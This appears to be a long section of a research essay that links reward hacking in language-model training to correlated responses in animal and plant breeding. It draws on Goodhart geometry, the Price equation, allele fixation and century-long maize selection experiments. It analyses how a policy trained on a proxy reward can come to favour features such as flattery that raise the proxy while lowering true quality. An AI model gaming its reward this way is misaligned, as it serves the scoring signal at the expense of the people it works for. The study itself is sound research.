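
### A geometric account

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the decline in gold reward without mentioning populations. They study small decision problems in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible lists form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces and corners. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, so it rises steadily in one direction across the polytope.

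Proxy and gold reward each have such a direction. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the polytope and moves straight along the proxy direction also gains gold reward. Eventually it reaches a face, because the frequency of an action cannot fall below zero. It must then turn and follow the face, and the new direction may reduce gold reward. The same can happen at each further face.

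In the three-type example, the policies form a triangle with corners at "always A", "always B" and "always C". Near the end of training, the policy moves along a path close to the side between B and C, where more proxy reward means less gold reward. Both the geometry and the Price equation thus show that the problem arises when most of the easy improvement is over and the two rewards disagree on the remaining choices.

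Unlike the proxy-gold correlation, the angle weights all actions equally, no matter how often the policy takes them. In the three-type example, the angle is 120 degrees even though the correlation under the starting policy is 0.83. A reward can therefore look well aligned on the starting policy's responses but badly aligned over the whole set of possible policies.

Karwowski and colleagues tested their account on grid worlds, random decision problems and tree-shaped ones, with 30,400 data points in all. Gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on the problems and rewards they chose, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in language models.

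They also derived a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance becomes so small that some reward within that angle could be about to fall. The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over all stochastic policies, this is possible only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two rewards is constant. In all other cases, some change of policy would raise the proxy's expected value and lower the expected true reward, though a particular training run may never make such a change.

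### Measuring the correlation during training

If the covariance changes during training, one remedy is to keep measuring it. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies language models for legal reasoning, proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent training steps. The correlation stays near 1 while the proxy is reliable and drifts towards zero or below as it fails.

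Such a measure could mislead in two ways. The window combines responses from successive policies, so if both rewards are rising over time, they can appear correlated even when they are uncorrelated within each policy's responses. A fall in the correlation can also be harmless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that when the goal and error are jointly normal, increasingly strict selection can push the correlation among the selected cases towards zero while the goal keeps rising. The correlation shrinks because the selected cases all have nearly the same proxy score. Under the small-step rule, gold reward starts to fall only when the covariance becomes negative.

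### A policy is not a population of organisms

One objection to using the Price equation here is that responses do not reproduce. They have no parents or genes, and the policy generates each one from scratch.

None of this affects the argument, because the Price equation requires only a set of types, their frequencies before and after a change, and a value for each type. The small-step formula, the sum along the path and the point about benchmarks don't depend on genetics either.

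The objection does limit what breeding experiments can show about language models. Training has no obvious counterpart to the reshuffling of alleles that makes some genetic correlations fade. An animal also passes on only part of its superiority to its offspring, whereas a response keeps its entire gold reward when it becomes more probable. The speed at which a genetic correlation changes in flies or cattle therefore cannot be used to estimate how fast the corresponding correlation changes for a policy. Breeding experiments can show that a correlation measured before selection may stop predicting the response to selection, but not whether this happens in a particular training run.

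### Gradient updates are not simple reweighting

A more serious objection is that the small-step rule adjusts each response's probability according to that response's own proxy reward, while reinforcement learning adjusts weights that all responses share. Raising the probability of one response therefore also changes the probabilities of others.

The Price equation still holds, because any two policies define a value of w for each response, whatever algorithm produced the change. Frank extends the equation to algorithms that update a single list of parameters, replacing the population's covariances with other measures of geometry. The total gain is still the sum of the gains from each update.

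The small-step formula does not survive intact. For a plain gradient step on the expected proxy reward, a more general version is

change in mean gold reward ≈ η · (gradient of mean proxy reward) · (gradient of mean gold reward)

where each gradient lists how fast the mean reward changes with each weight, and the product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Gold reward rises if the weight changes that improve the proxy also tend to improve gold. This depends on how the network generalizes, and no list of scores for existing responses can reveal that.

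In the suggestion experiment by Soubki and colleagues, for example, every suggestion in the evaluation prompts was wrong, so an answer that followed one would have earned no reward. Reweighting the answers to those prompts by reward would have made following suggestions less common. Instead, it became almost universal in some runs because the model had learned to follow suggestions on training prompts where they were often right. The Price equation tracked the change accurately, but the covariance between following and reward on the evaluation prompts would have had the wrong sign.

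Gradient steps can also change the speed of training. If each type in the three-type example had its own adjustable number, a plain gradient step would at first give B a proportional increase in probability about four times as large as C's, because rare answers contribute little to the gradient. The small-step rule favours C over B from the start. C would still eventually become the most probable type under plain gradient steps, but gold reward would follow a different path.

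Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that real algorithms also differ from the ideal. In their two tasks, PPO and GRPO gained far less reward at a given KL divergence than the theoretical maximum, while best-of-n sampling came close to it. The sum of proxy-gold covariances is therefore a model of training and will not match a real run exactly. The claim about benchmarks does not depend on an exact match. Shared weights are another reason why accuracy on the starting policy's responses may be a poor guide to training.

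### Training can produce responses nobody has sampled

Reweighting can only change the frequencies of existing responses, whereas training seems able to create new ones. In the Price equation, w is undefined for a response whose old probability was zero.

This is rarely a formal problem. A language model ordinarily gives every possible string of tokens some probability, however small, so w exists and the equation holds for each update. The small-step rule and the sum along the path also remain formally valid.

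The covariance that matters later in training may depend on responses so rare under the starting policy that no test of practical size could measure it at the start. The objection therefore strengthens the claim that a benchmark covers too little of the path the policy takes during training.

Soubki and colleagues' measurements show how quickly old samples can become uninformative. They calculated an effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would give an equally precise estimate. When they used 512 responses from one policy to describe the policy one update later, the effective sample size was between 369 and 485. In the version that trained all the layers, using responses from the starting policy to describe the policy three updates later gave an effective sample size between 6 and 12.

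These figures probably exaggerate how much response quality changed, because w depends on exact wording and differently worded answers can be equally good. The learning rate also affects how far a policy moves in three updates. Even so, a typical run has far more than three updates, and by the end the starting policy's responses may be a very poor sample of the responses the reward model scores.

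## How continued selection changes the correlation

Selective breeding moves a population away from its starting point, just as training moves a policy. Geneticists have identified several ways that selection changes the correlation between two traits, some within one generation and others over dozens. Each has a counterpart in a trained policy, though often a loose one.

### Less variation among the selected

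The fastest change happens before any animal reproduces. If a breeder keeps only the highest-scoring candidates, their scores cover a narrower range, which lowers the correlation among them. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Let k be the share of the variance in scores that selection removes. If scores are normally distributed, k depends only on the share of candidates kept, as Itoh notes in *Changes in genetic correlations by index selection* (1991). The formula is k = i(i − x), where i is the selection intensity and x is the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean. When the top 10% are kept, i is 1.755 and x is 1.282, so k is 0.83.

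Suppose that proxy and gold reward are jointly normal and each has a variance of 1. Gold reward is then ρ times the proxy reward plus an independent remainder with variance 1 − ρ². Selecting on the proxy doesn't affect the remainder. It reduces the proxy variance to 1 − k, the covariance to ρ(1 − k) and the gold variance to 1 − kρ². The new correlation is therefore

ρ′ = ρ · √((1 − k) / (1 − kρ²))

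The table starts from a correlation of 0.70. The accuracies come from the arcsine formula, which is only approximate here because the selected scores no longer have a bell-shaped distribution.

| Share kept | k | Correlation among those kept | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.70 | 75% |
| Top 50% | 0.64 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Top 25% | 0.76 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Top 10% | 0.83 | 0.37 | 62% |
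| Top 1% | 0.90 | 0.29 | 59% |

The reward model is as good in the last row as in the first. An extra point of proxy reward still brings 0.70 points of gold reward on average, but the remaining candidates differ less in proxy reward. A fall in accuracy from 75% to 62% on a trained policy's responses therefore doesn't show that the reward model has become worse. The slope of gold reward on proxy reward is a better check, because selection on the proxy alone leaves it unchanged in the normal model. A lower slope would suggest some other cause.

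Selection can also create a correlation where none existed. If the proxy reward is treated as the gold reward plus an independent error, gold reward and error have a correlation of −0.71 in the top 10% of the example above. This is because a mediocre response can pass the cut-off only if its error is large and positive.

The formula applies to a policy trained to reproduce the top tenth of its own responses exactly, but not to the small-step rule, which leaves the variances and the correlation unchanged when rewards are jointly normal. The amount of range restriction in a real training run therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the reward model.

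### What reproduction restores

In animals, some of the lost variation returns in the next generation. Half the variance in breeding values among offspring comes from differences between families, and selection shrinks that half. The rest arises within families, because each parent passes on a random half of its alleles. Under the infinitesimal model, in which many genes each have a tiny effect, selection hardly changes the variance within families. Barton and Véber trace the model's roots to Francis Galton's 19th-century observations of families.

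Selecting on a trait with heritability h² reduces the variance of the parents' breeding values by a fraction kh². Only half of that reduction reaches the offspring, so their genetic variance is

V′ = V · (1 − ½kh²)

This loss is the Bulmer effect, after Michael Bulmer, who derived it in 1971. For a second trait with genetic correlation r_G to the selected one, the same argument gives the range-restriction formula again, with ½kh² in place of k:

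r_G′ = r_G · √((1 − ½kh²) / (1 − ½kh²r_G²))

The change is usually much smaller than in the table above. In Itoh's examples, the traits have a heritability of 0.5, and a breeder keeps the top 10% of males and the top 50% of females, for an average k of 0.73. One generation of selection then lowers a genetic correlation of 0.70 to 0.66. If selection continues and the distributions stay roughly normal, the correlation settles at about 0.65. If selection stops, half of the change in the genetic variances and covariances disappears in the next generation.

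Selection on two traits at once changes the correlation more. With the same heritability and the same shares kept, selecting on the sum of two uncorrelated traits gives them a genetic correlation of about −0.10 in one generation, and a correlation of 0.30 falls to about 0.21. The correlation falls because an animal can reach a high total with less of one trait if it has more of the other. Itoh shows that this change always makes the two traits harder to improve together.

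The Bulmer effect also weakens the case for selecting on a substitute trait. With a genetic correlation of 0.8 between greenhouse and field growth, selecting pine seedlings in the greenhouse at first improved field growth 1.26 times as much as selection in the field did. If the breeder keeps the top 10% every generation, this ratio falls to about 1.14, because the more heritable greenhouse trait loses more of its variance. With a correlation of 0.65, greenhouse selection starts out slightly better than field selection (1.03) and ends up worse (0.92), even though no allele has changed noticeably in frequency. A breeder who compared only first-generation gains would then choose the wrong method for a long programme.

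Training has no close counterpart to the reshuffling of alleles, so the factor of one half does not apply to a policy. However, a KL penalty preserves some of the starting policy's variety.

### When the shared genes run out

Over a longer period, selection also changes how common each allele is. An allele of a gene reaches fixation when every animal carries two copies of it. That gene then stops contributing to the variation in any trait, and therefore to any correlation between traits.

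Bohren and colleagues modelled this process with genes that each have two alleles. If one allele has frequency q, and each copy adds a to the first trait and b to the second, the gene contributes 2q(1 − q)a² to the genetic variance of the first trait and 2q(1 − q)ab to the genetic covariance. Both contributions are largest at a frequency of 50% and zero at fixation. Selection on the first trait changes the frequency by about i·a·q(1 − q)/σ per generation, where σ is the standard deviation of the phenotype. For genes of small effect, the odds of the favoured allele, q/(1 − q), therefore grow by a constant factor each generation.

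Continued selection can reverse the correlation between two traits even when only two genes affect them. In a simple example, each copy of allele B at the first gene adds one unit to both traits, while each copy of allele C at the second adds one unit to trait 1 and subtracts one from trait 2. B starts at a frequency of 50% and C at 20%, and a breeder selects for higher values of trait 1.

| Odds of B and C | Frequency of B | Frequency of C | Genetic variance of each trait | Genetic covariance | Change in trait 1 | Change in trait 2 |
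|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 20% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled | 67% | 33% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Quadrupled | 80% | 50% | 0.82 | −0.18 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 16 times higher | 94% | 80% | 0.43 | −0.21 | 2.08 | −0.32 |

Trait 2 rises slightly, returns to its starting value and then falls. A forecast based on the initial genetic correlation of 0.22, in the first row, would have it rise by 0.26 by the time trait 1 has gained 1.20. The genetic variance is the same in the first and third rows, so a breeder who monitored only the variances would have no warning of the fall.

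The same arithmetic can describe a policy. Suppose half of its responses include a worked example, which raises both proxy and gold reward by one point, and a fifth include flattery, which raises proxy reward by one point but lowers gold reward by one. If the features occur independently and their effects add, the small-step rule multiplies the odds of each by the same factor. The proxy-gold correlation falls from 0.22 to zero and then to −0.22, as in the table.

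Real responses fit these assumptions only roughly, since the value of a worked example depends on whether it is correct, and all features share the same weights. The general process still applies, as in the earlier example with three kinds of answer. Once every response has a given feature, the remaining differences may be ones that the reward model scores inaccurately.

Bohren and colleagues cite Lanoy Hazel's argument that selecting for two traits together must eventually reduce their genetic correlation, because alleles that improve both reach fixation first. Sheridan and Barker (1974) described this as a general expectation with little experimental evidence. But the correlation can rise in the early generations if the alleles that improve both traits start out rare, because selection first makes them more common.

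Hazel's argument does not apply directly to training against a proxy, because the optimizer selects only on the proxy score and not on gold reward. The order in which features become universal therefore depends on their effects on the proxy and their starting frequencies. In the two-gene example, B nears fixation first only because it starts at a higher frequency. If B had started at 20% and C at 50%, the correlation would have begun at −0.22 and risen.

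### Why covariance changes faster than variance

The genetic variance of a trait is a sum of positive terms, one for each gene that affects it, while the covariance between two traits may also include negative terms that partly cancel the positive ones. Suppose that genes that raise both traits contribute 10 units to the variance of each, and genes that raise one trait but lower the other contribute 8. Each variance is then 18, and the covariance is 2. If the first group's contribution falls by a tenth, each variance drops to 17 (by 6%) and the covariance drops to 1 (by 50%).

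Selection can also easily change a covariance whose terms all have the same sign, because usually fewer genes contribute to it than to the variance. Bohren and colleagues conclude that forecasts from a population's starting variances and covariances become invalid much sooner for correlated responses than for direct ones. The exception is when the genetic correlation is close to 1, because nearly the same genes then contribute to the covariance and the variance.

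Selection can also move the correlated trait in the opposite direction from the selected trait, because the correlated trait changes in proportion to the covariance between them, which can be negative. The selected trait changes in proportion to its own variance, which is never negative. The same is true of gold and proxy reward under the small-step rule. In a related result, Ridenhour proves that selection brings a population near a fitness peak to that peak, however the genetic variances and covariances change, provided that the steps are small enough and genetic variation does not run out too quickly. If the genetic variance is too large relative to the curvature of the peak, each generation can overshoot the peak by more than the last. There is no comparable guarantee for a trait that is not itself under selection.

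### Unequal responses in opposite directions

In the two-gene example, upward and downward selection on trait 1 also do not change trait 2 by equal and opposite amounts, although the correlated-response formula implies they would. Once the odds have changed fourfold, upward selection has left trait 2 where it started, while downward selection has lowered it by 0.32. The genetic correlation is −0.22 after upward selection and 0.49 after downward selection, because downward selection makes the trade-off allele even rarer.

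Bohren and colleagues derived the condition for this asymmetry. With equal selection in both directions, the difference in covariance after one generation is

(4i/σ) · Σ a²b · q(1 − q)(1 − 2q)

where the sum runs over all genes. The difference is zero if every allele has a frequency of 50%, or if the contributions of common and rare alleles cancel. Otherwise the two directions diverge. Up to a constant, this sum is the third joint cumulant that gives the rate of change of proxy-gold covariance under the small-step rule, calculated gene by gene.

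The team also ran a computer model with genes that affected only one trait, a gene that raised both, and a gene that traded one for the other. In one version, all effects were equal, and every allele started at 50% except the trade-off allele, which started at 20%. Nine generations of selection on trait 1 raised it by 2.28 standard deviations and lowered trait 2 by 0.39. Selection on trait 2 instead raised it by 1.55 and trait 1 by 0.38. Based on the starting statistics, the two correlated responses should have been equal, but they had opposite signs.

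In another version, every allele started at a frequency of 50% and the genetic correlation started at zero. The gene that raised both traits had a larger effect on trait 1, and the trade-off gene had a larger effect on trait 2. The realized genetic correlation, calculated from the responses, was about −0.25 under selection on trait 1 and 0.25 under selection on trait 2. Each time, selection quickly used up the variation in the gene with the larger effect on the selected trait.

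These models had only four genes, so their alleles changed frequency quickly. Bohren and colleagues calculated that spreading the same genetic variance over n times as many genes slows the changes by a factor of about √n but doesn't affect whether the asymmetry eventually appears. They thought trade-off genes at frequencies other than 50% were probably the most common cause of the asymmetry in practice, and that a symmetrical result was perhaps more surprising than an asymmetrical one.

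Developers seldom train a policy to lower its proxy reward, so this asymmetry matters to them mainly for another reason. Training moves the policy towards the better responses, and a single correlation can hide poor ranking among those responses.

### Chance and the limit to selection

In a small population, alleles also become more or less common by chance, because the few parents pass on only a sample of the alleles in their generation. Geneticists call this drift. They measure its strength by the effective population size, N_e, which is the size of an idealized population in which drift would be equally strong.

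Drift can eliminate useful alleles. Hill and Rasbash (1986), in *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population*, use a formula for the probability that a favoured allele with starting frequency q eventually reaches fixation:

u = (1 − exp(−2N_e·s·q)) / (1 − exp(−2N_e·s))

Here s is the allele's selective advantage, which is the selection intensity multiplied by the difference in the trait, in standard deviations, between animals with two copies of the allele and animals with none. An allele with s = 0.05 and a starting frequency of 10% has a 21% chance of fixation if N_e is 20 and an 86% chance if N_e is 200.

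Alan Robertson developed a theory in 1960 of how drift limits the total response to selection. *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* (Roberts, 1966) summarizes the main result: if selection on each gene is weak and gene effects simply add up, the total gain equals 2N_e times the gain in the first generation. Drift removes a fraction 1/(2N_e) of the genetic variance per generation, so each generation's gain is slightly smaller than the last, and the gains sum to 2N_e times the first. Half of the total arrives within about 1.4N_e generations. With an N_e of 20, the total is 40 times the first gain, and half of it arrives within about 28 generations.

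Under stronger selection, favourable alleles become fixed sooner and the total gain falls short of this limit. In an example from Hill and Rasbash, heritability is 0.36, selection intensity is 1.67 and 200 genes have varying effects. With an N_e of 50, Robertson's limit is about 60 standard deviations, but their model predicts a final gain of about 8. The limit does not hold for every population, because dominant alleles can mask useful recessive ones that emerge later, and new mutations add variation.

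The theory implies that stricter selection speeds up early gain but can lower the total gain. Suppose that a breeder can test 100 animals per generation and that N_e equals the number of parents. Keeping the best 10 gives a selection intensity (i) of 1.75, while keeping the best 50 gives 0.80, so the stricter scheme gains more than twice as much in the first generation. But Robertson's limit on total gain is proportional to N_e × i, which is 17.5 for the strict scheme and 40 for the mild one. If selection on each gene is weak, the strict scheme stays ahead for about 50 generations and then falls behind. The limit is highest when the breeder keeps half of the animals.

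Something similar could happen to a policy that a developer repeatedly trains to imitate a few winning responses. Stricter selection would raise the proxy reward faster but leave fewer kinds of response to improve on later. The numbers from breeding don't apply to policies, however, because a policy has no parents to count. A response that has become rare also still has some probability, and a developer can return to a saved copy of an earlier policy.

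### Equal correlations, different responses

Drift makes correlated responses less predictable than direct ones because it moves the means of both traits by similar amounts, and the correlated response is usually smaller. For example, suppose two traits each have a heritability of 0.25, their genetic correlation is 0.3, N_e is 20 and the selection intensity is 1. After ten generations, the selected trait should have risen by about 2.5 standard deviations and the other by about 0.75. Drift adds a typical error of 0.35 to each, which is 14% of the direct response and 47% of the correlated one.

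Drift can also change the correlation. *Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance between leaf and flower* reports that in white campion, the covariance changed sign within four generations of selection in one line but not in its replicate.

Mark Gromko argued in 1995 that populations with equal genetic correlations can respond differently to selection, because different sets of genes can add up to the same correlation. Gromko, Briot and colleagues had already encountered this problem in fruit flies. *Selection on Copulation Duration in Drosophila melanogaster* (1991) contrasts a predictable direct response with an unpredictable correlated one.

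Two simple populations show how large the difference can be. In the first, half of the genetic variance in each trait comes from genes that raise both traits equally, and half comes from genes that affect only that trait. In the second, three quarters comes from genes that raise both traits equally, and one quarter comes from genes that raise one trait and lower the other by the same amount. Both populations have the same variances and a genetic correlation of 0.5, so the breeder's equation gives the same forecast for both.

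| Variation left in the genes that raise both traits | Correlation, first population | Correlation, second population |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| None | 0 | −1 |

The table assumes that the other genes keep all their variation. Once the shared genes reach fixation, further selection on one trait has no effect on the other trait in the first population and makes it worse in the second.

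The source of the correlation also matters. In *Unpredictability of Correlated Response to Selection*, Lascoux (1997) added linkage and starting allele frequencies to Gromko's explanation. *Pleiotropy or linkage?* found in simulations that genes affecting both traits usually maintain a higher correlation than separate genes close together on a chromosome, unless mutation rates are high.

Two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy on the starting policy's responses could differ in the same way as these two populations. One might miss some of what makes a response good and reward some irrelevant features, while the other rewards features that make responses worse. Training against the first would eventually stop helping, and training against the second would start to do harm. This is an inference from the arithmetic, which is the same in both settings, and it doesn't show how often real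 reward models with similar accuracy differ in this way.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

In general, correlated responses should be close to the forecast at first and then scatter around it, with some stopping early and some reversing. Direct responses should stay predictable for longer. Hill and Rasbash calculate that, in their example with 200 genes, the final direct gain would vary by less than 1% between replicate lines from one starting population. They add that it would vary considerably more between populations with the same heritability but different origins.

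The theory can give a time scale if the genes are known. Suppose a trait has a heritability of 0.25, its genes all have equal effects and allele frequencies of 50%, and a breeder keeps the top 20% of each generation. With 100 genes, the odds of each favoured allele double in about seven generations. With 10,000 genes, doubling takes about 70 generations. Doubling the odds eliminated the correlation in the two-gene example, but it might barely change the correlation in a population without trade-off genes.

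Breeders rarely know enough to make such a calculation. Hill and Rasbash note that long-term response depends on the number, frequencies and effects of the genes involved, which breeders usually cannot estimate from the starting population. A single correlation contains none of this information, so breeders cannot use it to calculate when the forecast will fail. Bohren and colleagues recommend re-estimating the variances and covariances each generation, and breeders who predict from DNA markers need to update their equations for a similar reason.

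Likewise, we can't tell from a reward model's benchmark score how soon we will need to remeasure the proxy-gold covariance during training, because neither accuracy nor correlation shows which features of the responses produced the score.

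## What long-term selection experiments found

If selection changes heritabilities and genetic correlations, forecasts based on the starting population should become less accurate over time, first for unselected traits. Geneticists have tested this by selecting flies, mice, sheep, poultry and maize, in some cases for more than a hundred generations. Livestock records cover far more animals but are harder to interpret, because feed, housing and the breeders' aims changed over the same years.

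### Forecasts for the selected trait

One test of the breeder's equation compares two estimates of heritability. The first comes from the resemblance between relatives in an unselected population. The second, realized heritability, is the response to selection divided by the selection differential. If the equation holds, the two should be about equal.

Thompson and Atkins (1994), in *Sources of information for estimating heritability from selection experiments*, cite a 1988 review by Sheridan, who compared the two estimates in experiments on many animal species and found no strong agreement. They also cite James's 1990 suggestion that sampling error was a major cause of the discrepancy. The two estimates could differ even in a perfectly measured population, because realized heritability usually covers several generations, during which inbreeding and selection reduce the genetic variance.

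Thompson and Atkins analysed an experiment on Scottish Blackface sheep that ran from 1956 to 1974. Researchers selected one flock for a longer cannon bone (a bone in the lower leg) relative to body weight and another for a shorter one, and bred a third at random. Each flock had about 270 ewes and 10 rams. The heritability was 0.70 in the random flock, but 0.57 when estimated from the difference between the two selected flocks. A forecast based on the random flock would have overstated that difference by about a fifth.

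The lower figure hardly changed, from 0.57 after four years of selection to 0.59 after nine and 0.57 after 19. The forecast would have been somewhat too high from the start but no worse after 19 years, which is only six or seven generations of sheep.

Fruit flies breed fast enough for experiments to follow selection over many generations. A series of papers in 1957 reported tests of the theory on flies selected for their number of bristles. *An experimental check on quantitative genetical theory. II* (Clayton, 1957) reports that the response slowed considerably in many lines after 20 generations, although some lines kept responding until the 30th. In many lines the response stopped abruptly even though genetic variation remained, so a breeder who measured only that variation would have wrongly predicted further gains.

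The most thorough test of direct forecasts comes from maize. In 1896, C.G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting the variety Burr's White for the oil and protein content of its kernels. He started four strains: High Oil, Low Oil, High Protein and Low Protein. In most generations, Hopkins and his successors planted seed from the most extreme fifth of the ears they analysed.

In *Predicted and actual responses during long-term selection for chemical composition in maize*, Leng (1961) applied the breeder's equation to every ten-generation period in each strain. For most periods, the heritability and standard deviation came from the previous ten generations. Of the 24 forecasts, five were reasonably accurate, 14 significantly too high and five significantly too low. So measuring the population again every ten generations did not make the equation reliable. Weather probably caused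 some of the errors, since each generation grew in a different season.

Earlier researchers had made 12 forecasts by extending trend lines, and only two or three proved right. The table shows the last four forecasts, which Woodworth and colleagues made after 50 generations. The figures are changes over the next ten generations, in percentage points of kernel weight.

| Strain | Forecast | Actual |
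|---|---|---|
| High Protein | 0 | +3.34 |
| Low Protein | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| High Oil | +1.80 | +0.53 |
| Low Oil | 0 | −0.23 |

The High Protein strain made the largest gain of the four, even though it had made no progress for the previous 12 generations and a forecast of no change had seemed sensible.

Leng got much better results by dividing oil content into two parts, the size of the germ and the percentage of the germ that is oil. Most of the oil in a maize kernel is in the germ, so the total depends mainly on these two. Between generations 6 and 40 of the High Oil strain, the germ grew from 14% to 21.5% of the kernel, while its oil content rose only from 42% to 47%. In the Low Oil strain, the germ stayed almost the same size but its oil content halved, from 30% to 15%.

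Extending these trends to generation 60 gave 14.9% oil for the High Oil strain and 0.65% for the Low Oil strain. The actual values were 14.8% and 0.77%, whereas the breeder's equation gave 17.2% and 1.20%. Leng already knew the actual values, so this is weaker evidence than a true forecast. It still suggests that knowing what produces a trait can be more useful than another measurement of its heritability.

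### Forecasts for unselected traits

In *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition*, Falconer treated growth on a good diet and growth on a poor diet as two traits. Falconer selected some lines of mice for growth on the good diet and others for growth on the poor one, and also measured how each set grew on the other diet. This gives two estimates of the genetic correlation between the traits, and the estimates should agree if the theory holds.

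The two estimates of the correlation agreed for the first four generations, at 0.67 and 0.65, according to Bohren and colleagues. But over generations 5 to 13, one estimate was 1.25 and the other was −0.02. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the correlated response that gave 1.25 was larger than the formula allows. The estimate of −0.02 means there was almost no correlated response. Falconer also observed large changes in the traits' standard deviations and thought that selection had changed the quantities in the formula.

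Clayton and colleagues found a different failure in their third 1957 paper, which Bohren and colleagues summarize. Flies selected for more abdominal bristles generally also gained bristles on the side of the thorax. Flies selected for fewer should have lost thorax bristles but showed no correlated response. The results were erratic, and the researchers suspected that drift matters a great deal when the genetic correlation is low.

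Bohren and colleagues mention several other mismatches, including those in two experiments on flour beetles and one on body weight and egg weight in chickens. Some of these mismatches are small. In a four-generation experiment on chickens, the genetic correlation between body weight and breast angle was about 0.55 when researchers selected on weight and 0.45 when they selected on breast angle. Sampling error could easily explain that difference.

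Sheridan and Barker (1974), in *Two-trait Selection and the Genetic Correlation II*, tested whether theory could at least predict the direction in which a genetic correlation changes. They selected fruit flies on two bristle counts at once for 22 generations, with lines for all four combinations of high and low. Theory suggested that selecting both traits in the same direction would lower the correlation and selecting them in opposite directions would raise it. Changes in individual lines were variable and unpredictable, but by generation 22 the correlation was, contrary to the theory, significantly larger in the lines selected in the same direction.

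Fifty years later, the theory's predictions were more accurate in a case study of a real population under selection. *Trajectories of genetic correlations in populations under selection* confirms that selection changes genetic correlations and finds that positive correlations declined roughly as the theory predicted. The agreement was better for a new measure calculated from individuals than for the ordinary correlation across the population.

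Other forecasts held up well. *Selection for weaning weight in Merino sheep* (Pattie, 1965) compared genetic correlations estimated from relatives with realized correlations, which were calculated from flocks selected for high or low weaning weight. The two broadly agreed. The realized correlation between weaning weight and body weight at 17 months was 0.72.

Selection also worked over a longer period in *Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility*, an experiment on female ducks crossed with males of another genus. Breeders selected for the number of fertile eggs, which roughly doubled. The table compares the expected and observed changes after 11 generations.

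| Trait | Expected change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Fertile eggs (selected) | 4.00 | 4.36 |
| Longest duration of fertility, in days | 4.53 | 4.45 |
| Hatched ducklings | 2.60 | 2.79 |
| Dead embryos | 1.08 | 1.57 |

The changes in duration and ducklings were within about 7% of expectation. The number of dead embryos, the one harmful side effect, had the largest error, rising 45% more than expected. However, the researchers calculated the expected changes using records from every later generation as well as the starting heritabilities and correlations, which makes close agreement easier to achieve than in a forecast from the first generation.

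*Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* reports the opposite result in medaka, a small fish. It estimated genetic variances and covariances from an unselected line and used them to predict the response in lines selected for large or small size. Body size changed less than predicted, and the shortfall was larger than estimation error and genetic drift could explain. The predicted direction of change in maturity was wrong.

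The successful forecasts mostly involve closely related traits, such as a sheep's weight at two ages, or fertile eggs and the ducklings that hatch from them. But forecasts can fail even for closely related traits. Falconer's two growth traits began with a correlation of about 0.66 and diverged after four generations. Some correlations persist without selection. *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria* describes a wild radish experiment in which nine generations of random mating did not weaken the genetic correlations among six floral traits. The paper finds no common pattern among studies of what maintains such correlations, but notes that few have been done.

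### A century of selection on maize

*From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews the Illinois experiment, which by 2005 had completed 106 generations of selection for high oil and 105 for high protein. Oil content in the High Oil strain rose from 47 to about 224 grams per kilogram of kernel, and protein in the High Protein strain rose from 109 to about 269. Both were still rising. The two low strains stopped responding to selection after about 76 generations, when the Low Oil strain had almost no oil left.

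Every year, researchers also measured protein in the oil strains and oil in the protein strains. The table gives the changes over the first 70 generations, in grams per kilogram.

| Strain | Unselected trait | Start | After 70 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Oil | Protein | 109 | about 150 |
| Low Oil | Protein | 109 | about 150 |
| High Protein | Oil | 47 | no change |
| Low Protein | Oil | 47 | 31 |

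Protein rose by about the same amount in both oil strains, and oil changed in only one of the two protein strains. The correlated-response formula predicts equal and opposite changes in each pair of strains, so no single genetic correlation between oil and protein could produce all four results.

Growing conditions may explain part of this pattern. Seed from the early generations had not survived to be grown beside later ones, and a change in the soil or weather could have raised protein in both oil strains. Trials that compared later generations of the High Oil strain side by side provide better evidence. Between generations 65 and 100, oil rose by 63 grams and protein by only 10. This fits the small positive correlation found in crosses between the strains.

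Starch changed much more predictably. In the same trials, it fell by 99 grams in the High Oil strain and, between generations 67 and 99, by 93 grams in the High Protein strain. When researchers reversed the selection for protein, starch rose as protein fell. In crosses between the high and low protein strains, the correlation between starch and protein was between −0.82 and −0.96. Starch makes up most of an ordinary kernel, so when protein's share rises, starch's share almost has to fall. A correlation caused by a physical constraint like this can last as long as the constraint does.

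The experiment also shows that a single statistic is a poor guide to long-term potential. In the High Oil strain, realized heritability fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. The gain per generation fell only from 2.2 grams to 1.6, so the selection differential must have grown from about 4 grams to about 20. The ears became more variable as oil content rose, which allowed the selected ones to exceed the average by more.

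Estimates of the genetic variation in the 1896 starting population changed as selection continued. After 76 generations, researchers estimated that the equivalent of 54 genes separated the two oil strains and 122 separated the two protein strains. By generation 90, further progress had raised these estimates to 69 and 173. The estimated starting frequency of alleles for high protein fell from 37% at generation 76 to 24% at generation 100, because alleles that start out rarer leave more room for improvement. Dudley concludes that progress was much greater than anyone could have predicted from the original variation.

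### Selected traits that kept responding

The high maize strains are not unusual in responding for so long. Hill's *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals and maize* describes several animal experiments of similar length.

- **Japanese quail** selected for body weight at four weeks were still responding after 97 generations, on each of two diets.
- **Mice** selected for body weight at 42 days in Dummerstorf, Germany, responded for 100 generations, although the effective population size was only about 60.
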